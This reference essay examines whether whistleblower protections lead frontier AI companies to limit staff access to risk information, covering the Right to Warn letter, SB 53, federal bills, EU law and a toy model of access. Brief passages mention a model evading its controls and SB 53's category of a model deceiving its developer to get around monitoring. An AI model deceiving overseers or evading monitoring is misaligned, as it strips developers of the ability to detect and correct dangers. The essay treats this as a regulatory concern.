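# Whether warning rights for employees lead AI companies to restrict internal information

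## The argument and where it began

A warning right is a legal or contractual protection for an employee who reports a danger to someone inside or outside the company. Since 2024, employees, legislators and campaigners have pressed for such rights at frontier AI companies, the few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They argue that these firms know things about their systems that nobody else knows, and that employees who fear dismissal or a lawsuit will keep quiet. One objection is that a company whose employees have this protection will let fewer of them see information they might report. If it restricts access far enough, some dangers that employees would have reported will go unreported because those employees never learn of them.

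The objection is a prediction about how people in companies behave, and it could be wrong at several points. An early version came up in June 2024, in a social media dispute over an open letter. The letter's best-known critic made a much narrower prediction than the general claim.

### What employees know

Once a company releases a model, regulators can learn from what customers, researchers, journalists and competitors find when they examine it. They get no such information about a model used only inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how staff may run versions of a model that comply with any request, give them write access to experimental code and let them launch training runs. US nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, but AI regulators cannot reliably establish on their own which of these internal systems exist or what they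 can do. Even California's 2025 AI law, which covers internal use, gives the state summaries of risk without the underlying evaluation data.

Employees have facts that outsiders lack. Some run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, and see results that the company may never publish. Others see incidents, such as a security breach or a model that gets around its controls. Many work with models that the public does not yet know exist. The people who run the tests also know how much time they had, which readers of the finished safety report may not be able to tell.

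Such a fact can matter a great deal even if no one has broken a law. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research group Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), gives a hypothetical case. Internal tests show that a model whose safeguards are easy to bypass gives very effective help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. A safety tester who wants to tell the government may have no violation to report.

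It is harder to say how much an employee needs to know before speaking up. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organization at fault, and at least 90% knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. If warnings mostly come from people with that knowledge, restricting information looks like an effective way to prevent them. But the sample includes only people who spoke up and whose reports succeeded, so it doesn't show how many partly informed employees kept quiet, or whether more information would have led them to speak.

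### Where a warning can go

An *internal warning* goes to someone within the company, such as a manager, the compliance team, an anonymous hotline or the board. A *warning to an authority* goes to a government body such as a regulator or a state attorney general, usually in confidence. A *public disclosure* goes to everyone, through a journalist or a post, and need not contain secrets. For example, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, but the passages that Fortune (2026) quoted were about attitudes and incentives, not test results.

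A *leak* is a release of confidential information that no law or company rule protects, whatever the motive. Whether a release is protected often depends on who receives it. An evaluation report sent to an attorney general may be a protected disclosure, while the same report sent to a newspaper may be a leak. A protected disclosure is one for which the law bars retaliation, based on what it contains, who receives it and what the employee reasonably believes. Retaliation is any punishment for a warning, including dismissal, demotion and the loss of equity, which for some AI researchers is worth millions of dollars.

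Employees often try several of these routes in turn. In half of the cases that Beri and Baker collected, the first report went to someone outside the organization, and in over 80% the last report did. A manager who receives an internal warning therefore has some reason to wonder whether the employee will later take it outside the organization.

### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

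The background was a scandal over OpenAI's exit paperwork, which threatened departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned unless they promised not to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign and believed that he was forfeiting millions of dollars. OpenAI backed down after the news site Vox published the story, as TIME recounted. The signatories' complaint went beyond that one clause, though. Companies held a great deal of non-public information about risk, they wrote, and had only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. Confidentiality agreements stopped employees from filling the gap, and ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it concentrates on illegal acts. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

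1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism through an employee's equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns with those bodies or with the public, so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
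4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle caused the trouble because, unlike the third, it has no exception for trade secrets. William Saunders, a signatory and former OpenAI safety researcher, explains the difference in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defines confidential information as anything non-public about the company, including how managers talk about fairness in a meeting. Trade secrets are the smaller set of technical facts that would let a rival copy the system. The third principle lets employees discuss confidential information except trade secrets, while the fourth covers all of it, provided that it bears on the concern.

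The main limit on the fourth principle is that employees should go first to an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, they remain free to go to the public. In either case, they should never release more than they need to. Saunders imagines an employee who files a report, gets no reply within the 30 days that company policy allows, and then talks to a journalist while revealing as little as possible. He counts it as misuse when somebody skips a working process and posts a rant full of intellectual property.

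The wording leaves open who decides that a process has failed. Saunders wanted companies not to retaliate even against an employee who publicly claims that it failed, which comes close to letting the employee decide.

### Achiam's objection

Joshua Achiam, then a research scientist at OpenAI, thought this was a serious mistake. He was not sceptical about AI risk. He later became OpenAI's Head of Mission Alignment, and in 2026 he signed an employees' letter in favour of being able to pace frontier development, as Zvi Mowshowitz records in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The 2024 argument took place mostly on X, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reproduces much of it.

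Achiam began by conceding that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form. But he argued that confidential information from a frontier lab can be dangerous in the wrong hands, even if the person who releases it means well. He thought the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose on their own judgment, and that it would have been enough to ask for freedom to discuss risk without confidential material.

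Achiam then pointed out that employees at these companies who worried about catastrophe had always been free to say so in public, and talked constantly about their "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster. Company leaders had allowed this and even supported it, despite many pressures not to. The one red line was sharing confidential information. He called this a trust equilibrium, and the term fits because each side's restraint gives the other a reason to continue. Leaders can tolerate public worrying as long as employees keep the company's secrets, and employees who can worry in public have less need to reveal them.

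Achiam argued that safety researchers who say they may speak out publicly will lose the trust of colleagues with a launch to protect. "Good luck getting product staff to add you to meetings," he wrote, if you tell them that you will sink their launch or talk about it afterwards whenever you feel morally obliged to. In another post, which TIME quoted, he described the letter as a "massive crack" in the trust that safety work at OpenAI depended on. The damage he feared would come well before anybody called a reporter, because safety staff who are left out of meetings cannot fix problems either.

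"Carte blanche" overstates what the signatories asked for, given the rule about which channels employees should use first. This weakens the prediction only a little, because product managers will decide whether to invite a safety researcher based on what they believe the researcher might do, and few will study the conditions in the fourth principle. TIME's own reservation is more serious. The argument depends partly on leaders behaving responsibly, and the events of the preceding months had put that in doubt at OpenAI.

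### The replies

Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that, in her experience, colleagues had brought her into launch discussions on their own initiative to hear her view of ethical concerns, even though they knew she might delay or stop the launch. She wrote that they did not want to launch with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. She added that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules for increasingly capable models.

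Askell's experience answers about half of what Achiam said. The flag he imagined came with two threats, to block the launch and to talk about it later, and her experience concerns only the first. Nothing in her account suggests that her colleagues expected her to take confidential material outside. They trusted her, and Achiam thought access depended on trust. Her account is decent evidence that someone with the power to hold up a product still gets invited when colleagues share her aims. It doesn't show whether they would still invite her if she had a right to publish.

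Two other small pieces of evidence point in opposite directions. Neel Nanda signed the letter under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, and according to AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, he still works there and runs a research team. Signing did not end his career, but he said at the time that he had nothing to warn about, and keeping his job does not show that he is told about sensitive launches. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee at the evaluation group METR, wrote in a comment that Mowshowitz also reproduces that she wanted a reputation for honouring what she signed, so that labs could trust her with confidential information. She listed reduced enthusiasm for collaborating and stricter enforcement of confidentiality among the informal powers that labs hold over their critics. She disliked this mechanism, which is very close to the one Achiam had in mind.

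Jacob Hilton, a signatory who had worked at OpenAI, argued that AI companies reassure the public mainly through voluntary commitments, which outsiders have no good way to check. His example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for testing models for severe dangers. He thought the document was thorough and well drafted, but said that the company was under great commercial pressure and that the testing team might get too little time to do the tests properly. An employee who notices this can tell only the company. If she goes public, she risks dismissal and a claim for damages. Hilton therefore called for assurances that companies will not punish responsible disclosure.

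Hilton's case is compatible with Achiam's account of the meetings, because the old arrangement may have kept safety staff well informed while giving the public no way to learn what they knew.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, took a position between the two. He found the first three principles uncontroversial but thought the fourth went too far, because no promise not to retaliate is credible and because the threat of releasing confidential information would itself do a lot of damage. He still rejected the reading of it as carte blanche. The letter groups all retaliation together, but he distinguished firing an employee who discloses secrets from suing or blackballing her, and thought it reasonable to ask companies to give up at least the latter two. He wanted strong internal procedures, backed by a government body that could take information in confidence. Where those fail and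 the stakes are high enough, he thought an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences, which he called a duty to warn rather than a right. In response to Achiam's point about meetings, he said that if a launch needs stopping, a company should want someone like Askell in the room.

OpenAI has not adopted the fourth principle, which would let employees go public as a fallback, so its effects have not yet been tested there. The policy that OpenAI (2026) published in January bans retaliation against employees who raise concerns and confirms their right to report to government agencies. It also keeps the ban on revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures.

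### Colleagues and managers

Achiam predicted that colleagues would quietly leave safety staff out. The broader claim is that management would adopt rules to compartmentalize information, so that each employee sees only what their assigned project requires.

Informal exclusion and formal restriction can happen together, but they work differently. Informal exclusion needs no decision by anyone in charge. People stop being invited, and no document records why. It falls on particular people because of what others expect of them, so a reputation for discretion can protect against it, as Askell's seems to have done. A formal restriction applies to people regardless of how discreet they are, and it leaves traces in access lists and policies that a researcher or a court could later examine. If a hotline is anonymous and nobody can tell who might use it, colleagues have no one to shun, and managers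 who want to prevent reports have to limit what everybody sees.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how governments could check one another's compliance with limits on AI, makes a claim close to the broader one. It discusses rewards and asylum for whistleblowers but expresses doubt that these would overcome a major effort at "compartmentalization and employee loyalty" by the party under inspection. That party is hiding a violation of an agreement, however, and an ordinary company with mixed motives may never go to such trouble. Managers can also take the cruder step of dispersing the people who understood the danger, which requires no new limits on who may read what. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed in June 2024 that when idealistic employees speak out, tech companies tend to dissolve the team in a reorganization and announce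 that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

### Four links

Put generally, the claim is a chain, and in its full form it fails if any link breaks:

1. Protection raises the expected number of warnings.
2. The company expects to lose by those warnings.
3. For that reason, it narrows access to the facts that would prompt them.
4. The narrowing cancels the gain.

Protection probably raises the number of warnings. LawAI argues that anything that reduces a potential whistleblower's uncertainty, or makes reporting easier, will bring more people forward, and fear of retaliation was a concern for the whistleblower in over 40% of the cases that Beri and Baker studied. But protection does little for someone who expects nobody to listen. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, by Ganz and Koch, cites an AIWI survey of frontier lab employees in which every respondent had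 little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

It is unclear whether companies expect to lose from warning rights. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to a 2026 report in The Information. But a company's managers may not believe what it tells legislators, and Anthropic openly supported California's law. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, expects companies to benefit. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* he argued that legal protections push companies to improve their internal channels, so that senior managers hear of problems before they become scandals. Whether a company restricts information depends on what its managers expect, and they may be mistaken. If they overestimate how many warnings a law will produce, they could restrict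 access even though it has produced hardly any.

The third link is the hardest to establish, because AI companies have other reasons to keep secrets from their own staff. Concern about foreign spies, competitors or unprotected leaks could lead to the same restrictions. A restriction is evidence for the claim only if the company would have allowed wider access without the warning right.

For the last link some arithmetic helps. Call the employees who can see a given fact and understand that it signals danger the *informed pool*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pool has 100 members and each has a 2% chance of giving a warning, which makes two expected warnings. Protection doubles the chance to 4%, and the expected number rises to four. If the company responds by cutting the pool to 75, the number falls to three, and half of the gain has gone. That lost part is the *offset*. At a pool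 of 50 the offset is complete, and below 50 the public would have been better off, by this count, without the protection. In general, if protection raises each person's chance of warning from $p_0$ to $p_1$ and the company shrinks the pool from $N_0$ to $N_1$, the gain vanishes when

$$\frac{N_1}{N_0} = \frac{p_0}{p_1}.$$

The sum wrongly gives every member of the pool equal weight. Losing the one engineer who can read the raw test data may matter more than losing thirty people who saw a summary slide. The sum also counts warnings, but the public needs a high *sensor value*, the chance that a real danger known inside the company reaches an outside authority in time and in credible form. One warning from somebody who ran the test could be worth more than three vague warnings from people who have heard rumours.

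## What the law protects and what it lets employers restrict

The law that protects an employee determines how much risk a warning poses to a company and what the company may lawfully do to prevent one. Most people who work on frontier models are in California, where two statutes apply. The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) protects whistleblowers in every industry. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, adds rules for developers of the largest AI models. The governor signed it on September 29, 2025, and FindLaw lists its whistleblower provisions as current law from January 1, 2026.

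At the U.S. federal level there are only proposals. The main one is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. In the European Union, a 2019 directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law, and Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

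| Law | Who has the right | What they may report | Who may receive it | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Code 1102.5 (in force) | Any employee | A violation of any law or regulation | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Damages, lawyers' fees, and a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which goes to the employee |
| SB 53 (in force) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's safety rules | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate | Lawyers' fees, court orders against the retaliation, and a heavy burden of proof on the company |
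| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and independent contractors, present or former | A failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, a violation of federal law, or a security lapse | A regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress, a superior, or a colleague able to act | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| EU directive with the AI Act (Article 87 applies from August 2, 2026) | Workers, contractors, shareholders, trainees, and relatives or colleagues who could suffer for the report | A breach of the AI Act | The company, a national or EU authority, and in some cases the public | Compensation and penalties under national law, with the burden of proof on the employer |

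### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53 gives its most important right only to a *covered employee*, which it defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident. The first three are harm from the theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, if it does so outside a test and in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

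Covered employees may report a danger even if the company has broken no law, but only if the danger comes from a *catastrophic risk*. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, it commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or it escapes the control of its developer or user. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and neither would hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. The definition also excludes any cyberattack that a human directs, however large.

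Everyone else at the company relies on section 1102.5, which covers only reports of legal violations. SB 53 expressly preserves that right and adds many requirements whose violation employees can report. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. No frontier developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and each must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

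The safety tester who sees a company release a model that helps with biological weapons is almost certainly a covered employee, so she can report the danger itself to the attorney general. A product engineer who reads the same test results is protected only if he reasonably believes that the company lied about the results, skipped something its framework promised, or otherwise broke the law. To believe that, he has to know what the company did as well as what the model can do.

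It is unclear exactly which employees SB 53 protects. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes a broad reading, which would cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, and a narrow one, which would cover only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most people whose work relates to safety, and expects that a court may have to decide. The law mostly excludes contractors. An earlier draft protected contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, which LawAI considered close to ideal, but the legislature dropped them. Ganz and Koch add that protection for outside evaluation organizations was removed at the last minute, so a company can still use a nondisclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from telling a regulator about a danger.

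The law also covers only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. By the institute's count in January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify, and only OpenAI was large enough for the framework requirement to apply. Employees of developers below the threshold are protected only by section 1102.5.

### Reassigning duties

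Whether the law covers an employee depends on that person's responsibilities, which the employer assigns. A company might therefore be able to shrink the protected group by reassigning responsibilities, without dismissing anyone or hiding anything.

Suppose 60 people share the work of testing models for dangerous capabilities. The company names ten of them as risk owners and gives the other 50 the title of research engineer, though their daily work hardly changes. The 50 lose the right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law if a court goes by their job descriptions, but keep it if the court goes by the work they do. SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally, which favours the second reading. A company that wanted to limit who can report could more safely give the testing to contractors, because SB 53 gives them no such right.

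The law limits how far a company can take this. A large developer's framework has to describe how it assesses the risks of using models internally, secures their weights and responds to incidents, so someone must hold those duties. Moving an employee to other work because she made a report would be retaliation. A developer must also notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by giving them written notice each year and getting an acknowledgement from each one. A company that chooses the written notice needs a list of the employees it considers covered, and an investigator could later see whether the list had shrunk.

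Reassignment removes employees' protection without limiting what they know. The 50 research engineers still see the test results and can still do their jobs. For a company that wants fewer protected warnings, this would be much easier than compartmentalization, which makes the work harder. The federal bill would rule out reassignment as a way to avoid protected reports because it covers every employee and contractor regardless of duties, so a company that wants to prevent those reports would have to limit what people know. A broader law therefore protects more potential whistleblowers and also gives companies a stronger reason to restrict access, although nobody has yet measured whether they respond this way.

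Protecting only a small group of employees can also make their reports less anonymous. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The institute warns that if a company lets nobody else use the channel, it can probably work out who sent a report, and that nothing in the law explicitly stops it from trying.

### The federal proposals

Grassley's bill went to a Senate committee in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons filed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The paper credits the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered independent contractors,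 including former ones. AIWI notes that the bill's list of protected people includes no one beyond employees and independent contractors.

The Senate doesn't take up a filed amendment unless a senator calls it up. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists dozens of amendments to the same defense bill, each "ordered to lie on the table". Lobbying over the bill continued into October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the armed services committees of both chambers. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, an undated summary of the matching spending bill, cites the defense bill by its Senate number.

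The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan proposal that was still a draft in August 2026, also has whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues, writing that month, rank it behind Grassley's bill. They say the current proposals together would protect anyone who reasonably believes what they report, cover both internal and external reports, and bar clauses that send disputes to private arbitration. None of these federal proposals appears to have become law by early December.

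Congress could also take protection away. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal safety bill. The bill would override some state AI laws, including SB 53, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). After criticism, the company said it would revise that part. If a federal law displaced SB 53's safety duties, section 1102.5 could remain in force but become much less useful to AI employees, because they would have far fewer violations to report.

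### When cutting access is unlawful

Nothing in the American texts entitles an employee to see a test result or attend a launch meeting. Whether a company breaks the law by restricting access depends on whom it excludes and why.

The clearest case is an evaluator who reports a danger to the attorney general and loses access to the evaluation results a week later. Under *Yanowitz v. L'Oréal* (2005), California courts ask whether an employer's action materially affected the terms, conditions or privileges of employment. Losing the results would prevent her from doing most of her job, so she would have a good claim, while an employee left off one meeting invitation probably would not. Under SB 53, once the evaluator shows that her report probably contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have cut her access anyway. She can ask for a court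 order in the meantime, and the judge must consider how the company's conduct might frighten other covered employees. The federal bill forbids employers to discriminate "in any other manner" over a report, which seems broad enough to cover restricting access.

The law is less clear when the company acts before an employee has reported anything. Section 1102.5 bars retaliation against an employee because the employer believes that she "may disclose" information, which could cover a manager who shuts out a known critic as a precaution. But SB 53's own ban covers retaliation "for disclosing", and the federal bill's covers an employee's lawful acts, so both appear to require that she has done something. An employee excluded because she might report a crime therefore has a stronger claim than one excluded because she might report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Even section 1102.5 requires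 her to have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation, and she has no information on which to base that belief if the company shuts her out early enough.

A general need-to-know policy is even safer legally for the company because it also applies to people who have never reported anything, which makes it hard for anyone to show that it was punishment for reporting. Section 1102.5 forbids policies "preventing an employee from disclosing information", but it exempts policies that implement trade-secret confidentiality, and a company would describe nearly any rule about who sees model details as protecting trade secrets.

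SB 53 has no such exemption for covered employees, but it prohibits rules that prevent *disclosing* information when the employee reasonably believes it shows a danger or a violation. This most naturally reads as protecting employees who already have the information. A plaintiff could argue that keeping employees ignorant is the surest way to prevent disclosure and that courts should read the law liberally. That argument would probably need strong evidence of motive, such as a memo proposing to cut access so that fewer people could go to the attorney general.

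Compartmentalization rules usually also limit whom insiders may talk to, which exposes the company to more legal risk. Suppose a project's members may not discuss the work with anyone outside it, including the head of safety. If she is a covered employee with authority to investigate, SB 53 lets a covered member of the project tell her about a catastrophic danger, and a rule that prevents this is unlawful. The company can keep the project closed, but it needs an exception for protected reports. Work for the government may be different, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

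Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, is worded more broadly. It forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating with the agency about a possible securities violation. According to LawAI, the SEC often charges companies whose nondisclosure agreements make no exception for reports to the agency. In the first such case, in 2015, it fined the engineering firm KBR over wording that required witnesses in internal investigations to get the legal department's permission before discussing those investigations, though the agency knew of nobody the wording had stopped.

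In 2022 the SEC applied the rule to the removal of an employee's access. An employee of NS8, a fraud-detection startup, had complained that the company was inflating its customer numbers and said he would tell investors. According to the SEC's order, the co-founder David Hansen then helped remove the employee's access to the company's computer systems, and the agency treated this as impeding him. Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented because she did not think the order showed how Hansen had hindered the employee from contacting the SEC. Her objection would be much stronger against a general need-to-know policy, which leaves everyone free to call the agency about what they know. Hansen settled, so no court ruled on the SEC's theory. His case also involved a single employee who had already complained.

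Lawmakers also want some restriction. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer by "internal or external parties". The federal bill would let employees report any security lapse that might allow someone to steal advanced AI technology, which could include giving too many people access to it. A company that tightened access after such a law passed could truthfully say it was complying, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was doing so for security or to have fewer witnesses.

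One part of SB 53 gives companies a reason to tell employees more. Employees may report a company that fails to notify the state of a critical safety incident on time. The Institute for Law & AI reasons that a company will want its staff to know when it has notified the state, so that they don't report a failure that never happened. This gives the company a reason to inform only those employees who already know about the incident.

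### Tying protection to company policies

Besides restricting access, a company might respond to a badly designed right by keeping its internal policies weak. In early 2025 a California advisory group on frontier AI drafted a report that seemed to recommend protecting employees who report risks that violate company policies. In their response, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025), two LawAI researchers writing in their own names, argued that a law limited to such reports would "perversely discourage" companies from adopting strong internal policies.

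Suppose one company promises to test every model for biological-weapons capability over at least four weeks, and another promises only to test "appropriately". Both then release a model after three days of testing. If the law protects only employees who report a broken company policy, it covers an employee of the first company but not the second, though the danger is the same. Any company that expected to be reported could reduce its exposure by promising less, and the public would lose some of the safety practice along with the warnings. Bullock and Arnold preferred to make protection depend on how serious and how likely the danger is, as several existing laws do.

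SB 53 follows this advice for covered employees, who can report a catastrophic danger regardless of what the company has promised. For other staff, a weaker form of the incentive remains. A large developer must have a framework that addresses ten listed topics, but it decides how specific to be. Each precise commitment adds another possible breach that ordinary employees may report, and gives the attorney general another ground for a fine of up to $1 million. The company can weaken a commitment later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

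That publication rule is a safeguard because journalists and rivals can compare two versions of a framework and see that the company has dropped a promise. No equivalent rule covers access lists, so they cannot tell when, for example, 40 engineers stop receiving test results.

### Trade secrets and the public

American law has no equivalent of the protection for last-resort public disclosure that the Right to Warn signatories asked for. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, conclude that the federal bill would probably not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

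Lawmakers have reasons not to protect every disclosure. LawAI argues that a law protecting all disclosures about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's weights and methods by hiring one employee who had access to them. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help someone reproduce it.

The EU directive comes much closer to what the signatories asked for. It protects a person who goes public after an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time, or who has reasonable grounds to believe that a breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. A disclosure that meets the directive's conditions can lawfully include trade secrets. The disclosure must concern a breach of EU law, but the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a company that ignored a grave danger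 might well be in breach.

The EU whistleblower directive is of limited use to an employee in San Francisco. Ganz and Koch suggested that American insiders might take their concerns to the EU's AI Office, which has opened a channel for whistleblowers. But the directive works through the national laws of member states, and SB 53's list of outside recipients includes only the attorney general and "a federal authority". Neither law may protect an American who reports a catastrophic risk to the AI Office.

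Even a confidential report to an American authority can carry some legal risk if it contains trade secrets. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The new AI provisions protect reports of dangers that break no law, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill expressly extends the immunity to those reports. The federal bill protects only "lawful" acts, so a company could argue that revealing a trade secret without a suspected violation was not lawful. An employee who knew of this argument might leave out the technical evidence that would make her report convincing.

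On paper, a protected disclosure in the United States poses a fairly small threat to a company's secrets. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. The attorney general may share them with other parts of government but must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets and security, and the annual summaries due from January 2027 must leave out details that would put either at risk. The federal bill is looser because it lets an employee go to any member of Congress and does not require the member to keep the information confidential. The Constitution shields members from lawsuits over what they say during legislative business. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel used a subcommittee hearing to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

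A company worried about losing its technology to a competitor has more to fear from leaks and theft than from an employee who calls the attorney general. But that call can still cause the company considerable trouble, because the state may learn of a danger before the company has decided what to say about it, and may start asking questions during a launch.

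## When a company gains by informing fewer employees

A company can make a warning from an employee less likely by telling fewer employees about the danger, but it then loses their help. Engineers who can't see test results may repeat a mistake that a colleague has already found, and a security team that hears about a break-in late starts repairs late. A small model helps show when a company would accept that loss.

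### A model of access

The model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A company employs $N$ people and lets $n$ of them see a dangerous fact. Their access is worth $b\ln n$ to the company, so each doubling of the group adds the same amount, about $0.69b$. Each informed person independently gives a warning with probability $p$, and the chance that nobody does is $(1-p)^n$. With $\lambda=-\ln(1-p)$, which is almost equal to $p$ when $p$ is small, that chance becomes $e^{-\lambda n}$. The first warning costs the company $L$ in investigations, delay and bad publicity, and further warnings cost nothing more. The company chooses $n$ to maximize

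$$V(n)=b\ln n-L\left(1-e^{-\lambda n}\right).$$

Informing one more person adds about $b/n$ to the value of the work and $L\lambda e^{-\lambda n}$ to the expected cost of a warning. If the best $n$ is below $N$, these two amounts must be equal there. Writing $x=\lambda n$, this gives

$$x\,e^{-x}=\frac{b}{L}.$$

The left side rises from zero to a peak of $1/e$, about 0.37, at $x=1$ and then falls. If $b/L$ is above 0.37, meaning that a warning costs less than about $2.7b$, the equation has no solution and the company does best to inform everyone.

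If $b/L$ is below 0.37, there are two solutions. The smaller one is a local maximum of $V$ and the larger one is a local minimum. $V$ rises again past the minimum because a warning is already likely when that many people are informed, and telling one more adds little to the risk. The company therefore has to compare the smaller solution with informing all $N$ people.

The table gives the company's best choice for $N=1{,}000$ and $b=10$, with the resulting chance of at least one warning.

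| Cost of a warning | $p=0.001$ | $p=0.002$ | $p=0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L=20$ | 1,000 people, 63% | 1,000 people, 86% | 1,000 people, 99% |
| $L=30$ | 619 people, 46% | 309 people, 46% | 1,000 people, 99% |
| $L=100$ | 112 people, 10.6% | 56 people, 10.6% | 22 people, 10.6% |

At $L=20$ the company doesn't restrict information, so a law that doubles each employee's chance of warning from 0.001 to 0.002 has its full effect, raising the chance of at least one warning from 63% to 86%.

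At $L=100$ the same law produces no extra warnings. The company was already keeping the fact to 112 people, which lost it 21.9 in work but avoided 52.7 in expected trouble. If it had kept informing all 112 after the law passed, the chance of a warning would have risen to 20%. Instead it halves the group to 56, which keeps the chance at 10.6%. The company also loses a further 6.9 in work, and if some of that was safety work, the public is worse off than before the law.

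In the middle row, where $L=30$, the company responds to a doubling of $p$ by halving the group, as it does at $L=100$. But at $p=0.005$ it informs everyone, because holding the chance of a warning at 46% would mean confining the fact to about 124 people, losing 20.9 in work to save 16 in expected trouble. The company switches to informing everyone between $p=0.0023$ and $p=0.0024$, and the chance of a warning jumps from 46% to about 91%. A modest warning right can therefore achieve nothing at a company where a stronger one would achieve a great deal. This doesn't help much when warnings are very damaging to the company, though. At $L=100$, each employee's chance of warning would have to exceed about 31% before the company informed everyone.

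A law may also raise $L$, for instance by giving the authority that receives warnings more power to act on them. If $L$ goes from 100 to 200 while $p$ stays at 0.001, the company cuts the group from 112 to 53, and the chance of a warning falls by half, to 5.1%.

### How fast the work suffers

The logarithm makes the offset at $L=100$ exactly complete. With it, the company loses as much by halving the group from 800 people to 400 as from 20 to 10, but real work may not behave that way.

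For any value of access $B(n)$, the condition for the best group size becomes $nB'(n)=L\,x\,e^{-x}$. The left side measures the value lost when the group shrinks by a small percentage. Suppose protection doubles $\lambda$ and the company halves $n$. The right side is then unchanged, so the company stops there only if the left side is unchanged too. If a percentage cut loses more value in the smaller group, the company stops sooner and some of the increase in the chance of a warning remains. If it loses less, the company keeps cutting, and the chance of a warning ends up lower than before the law.

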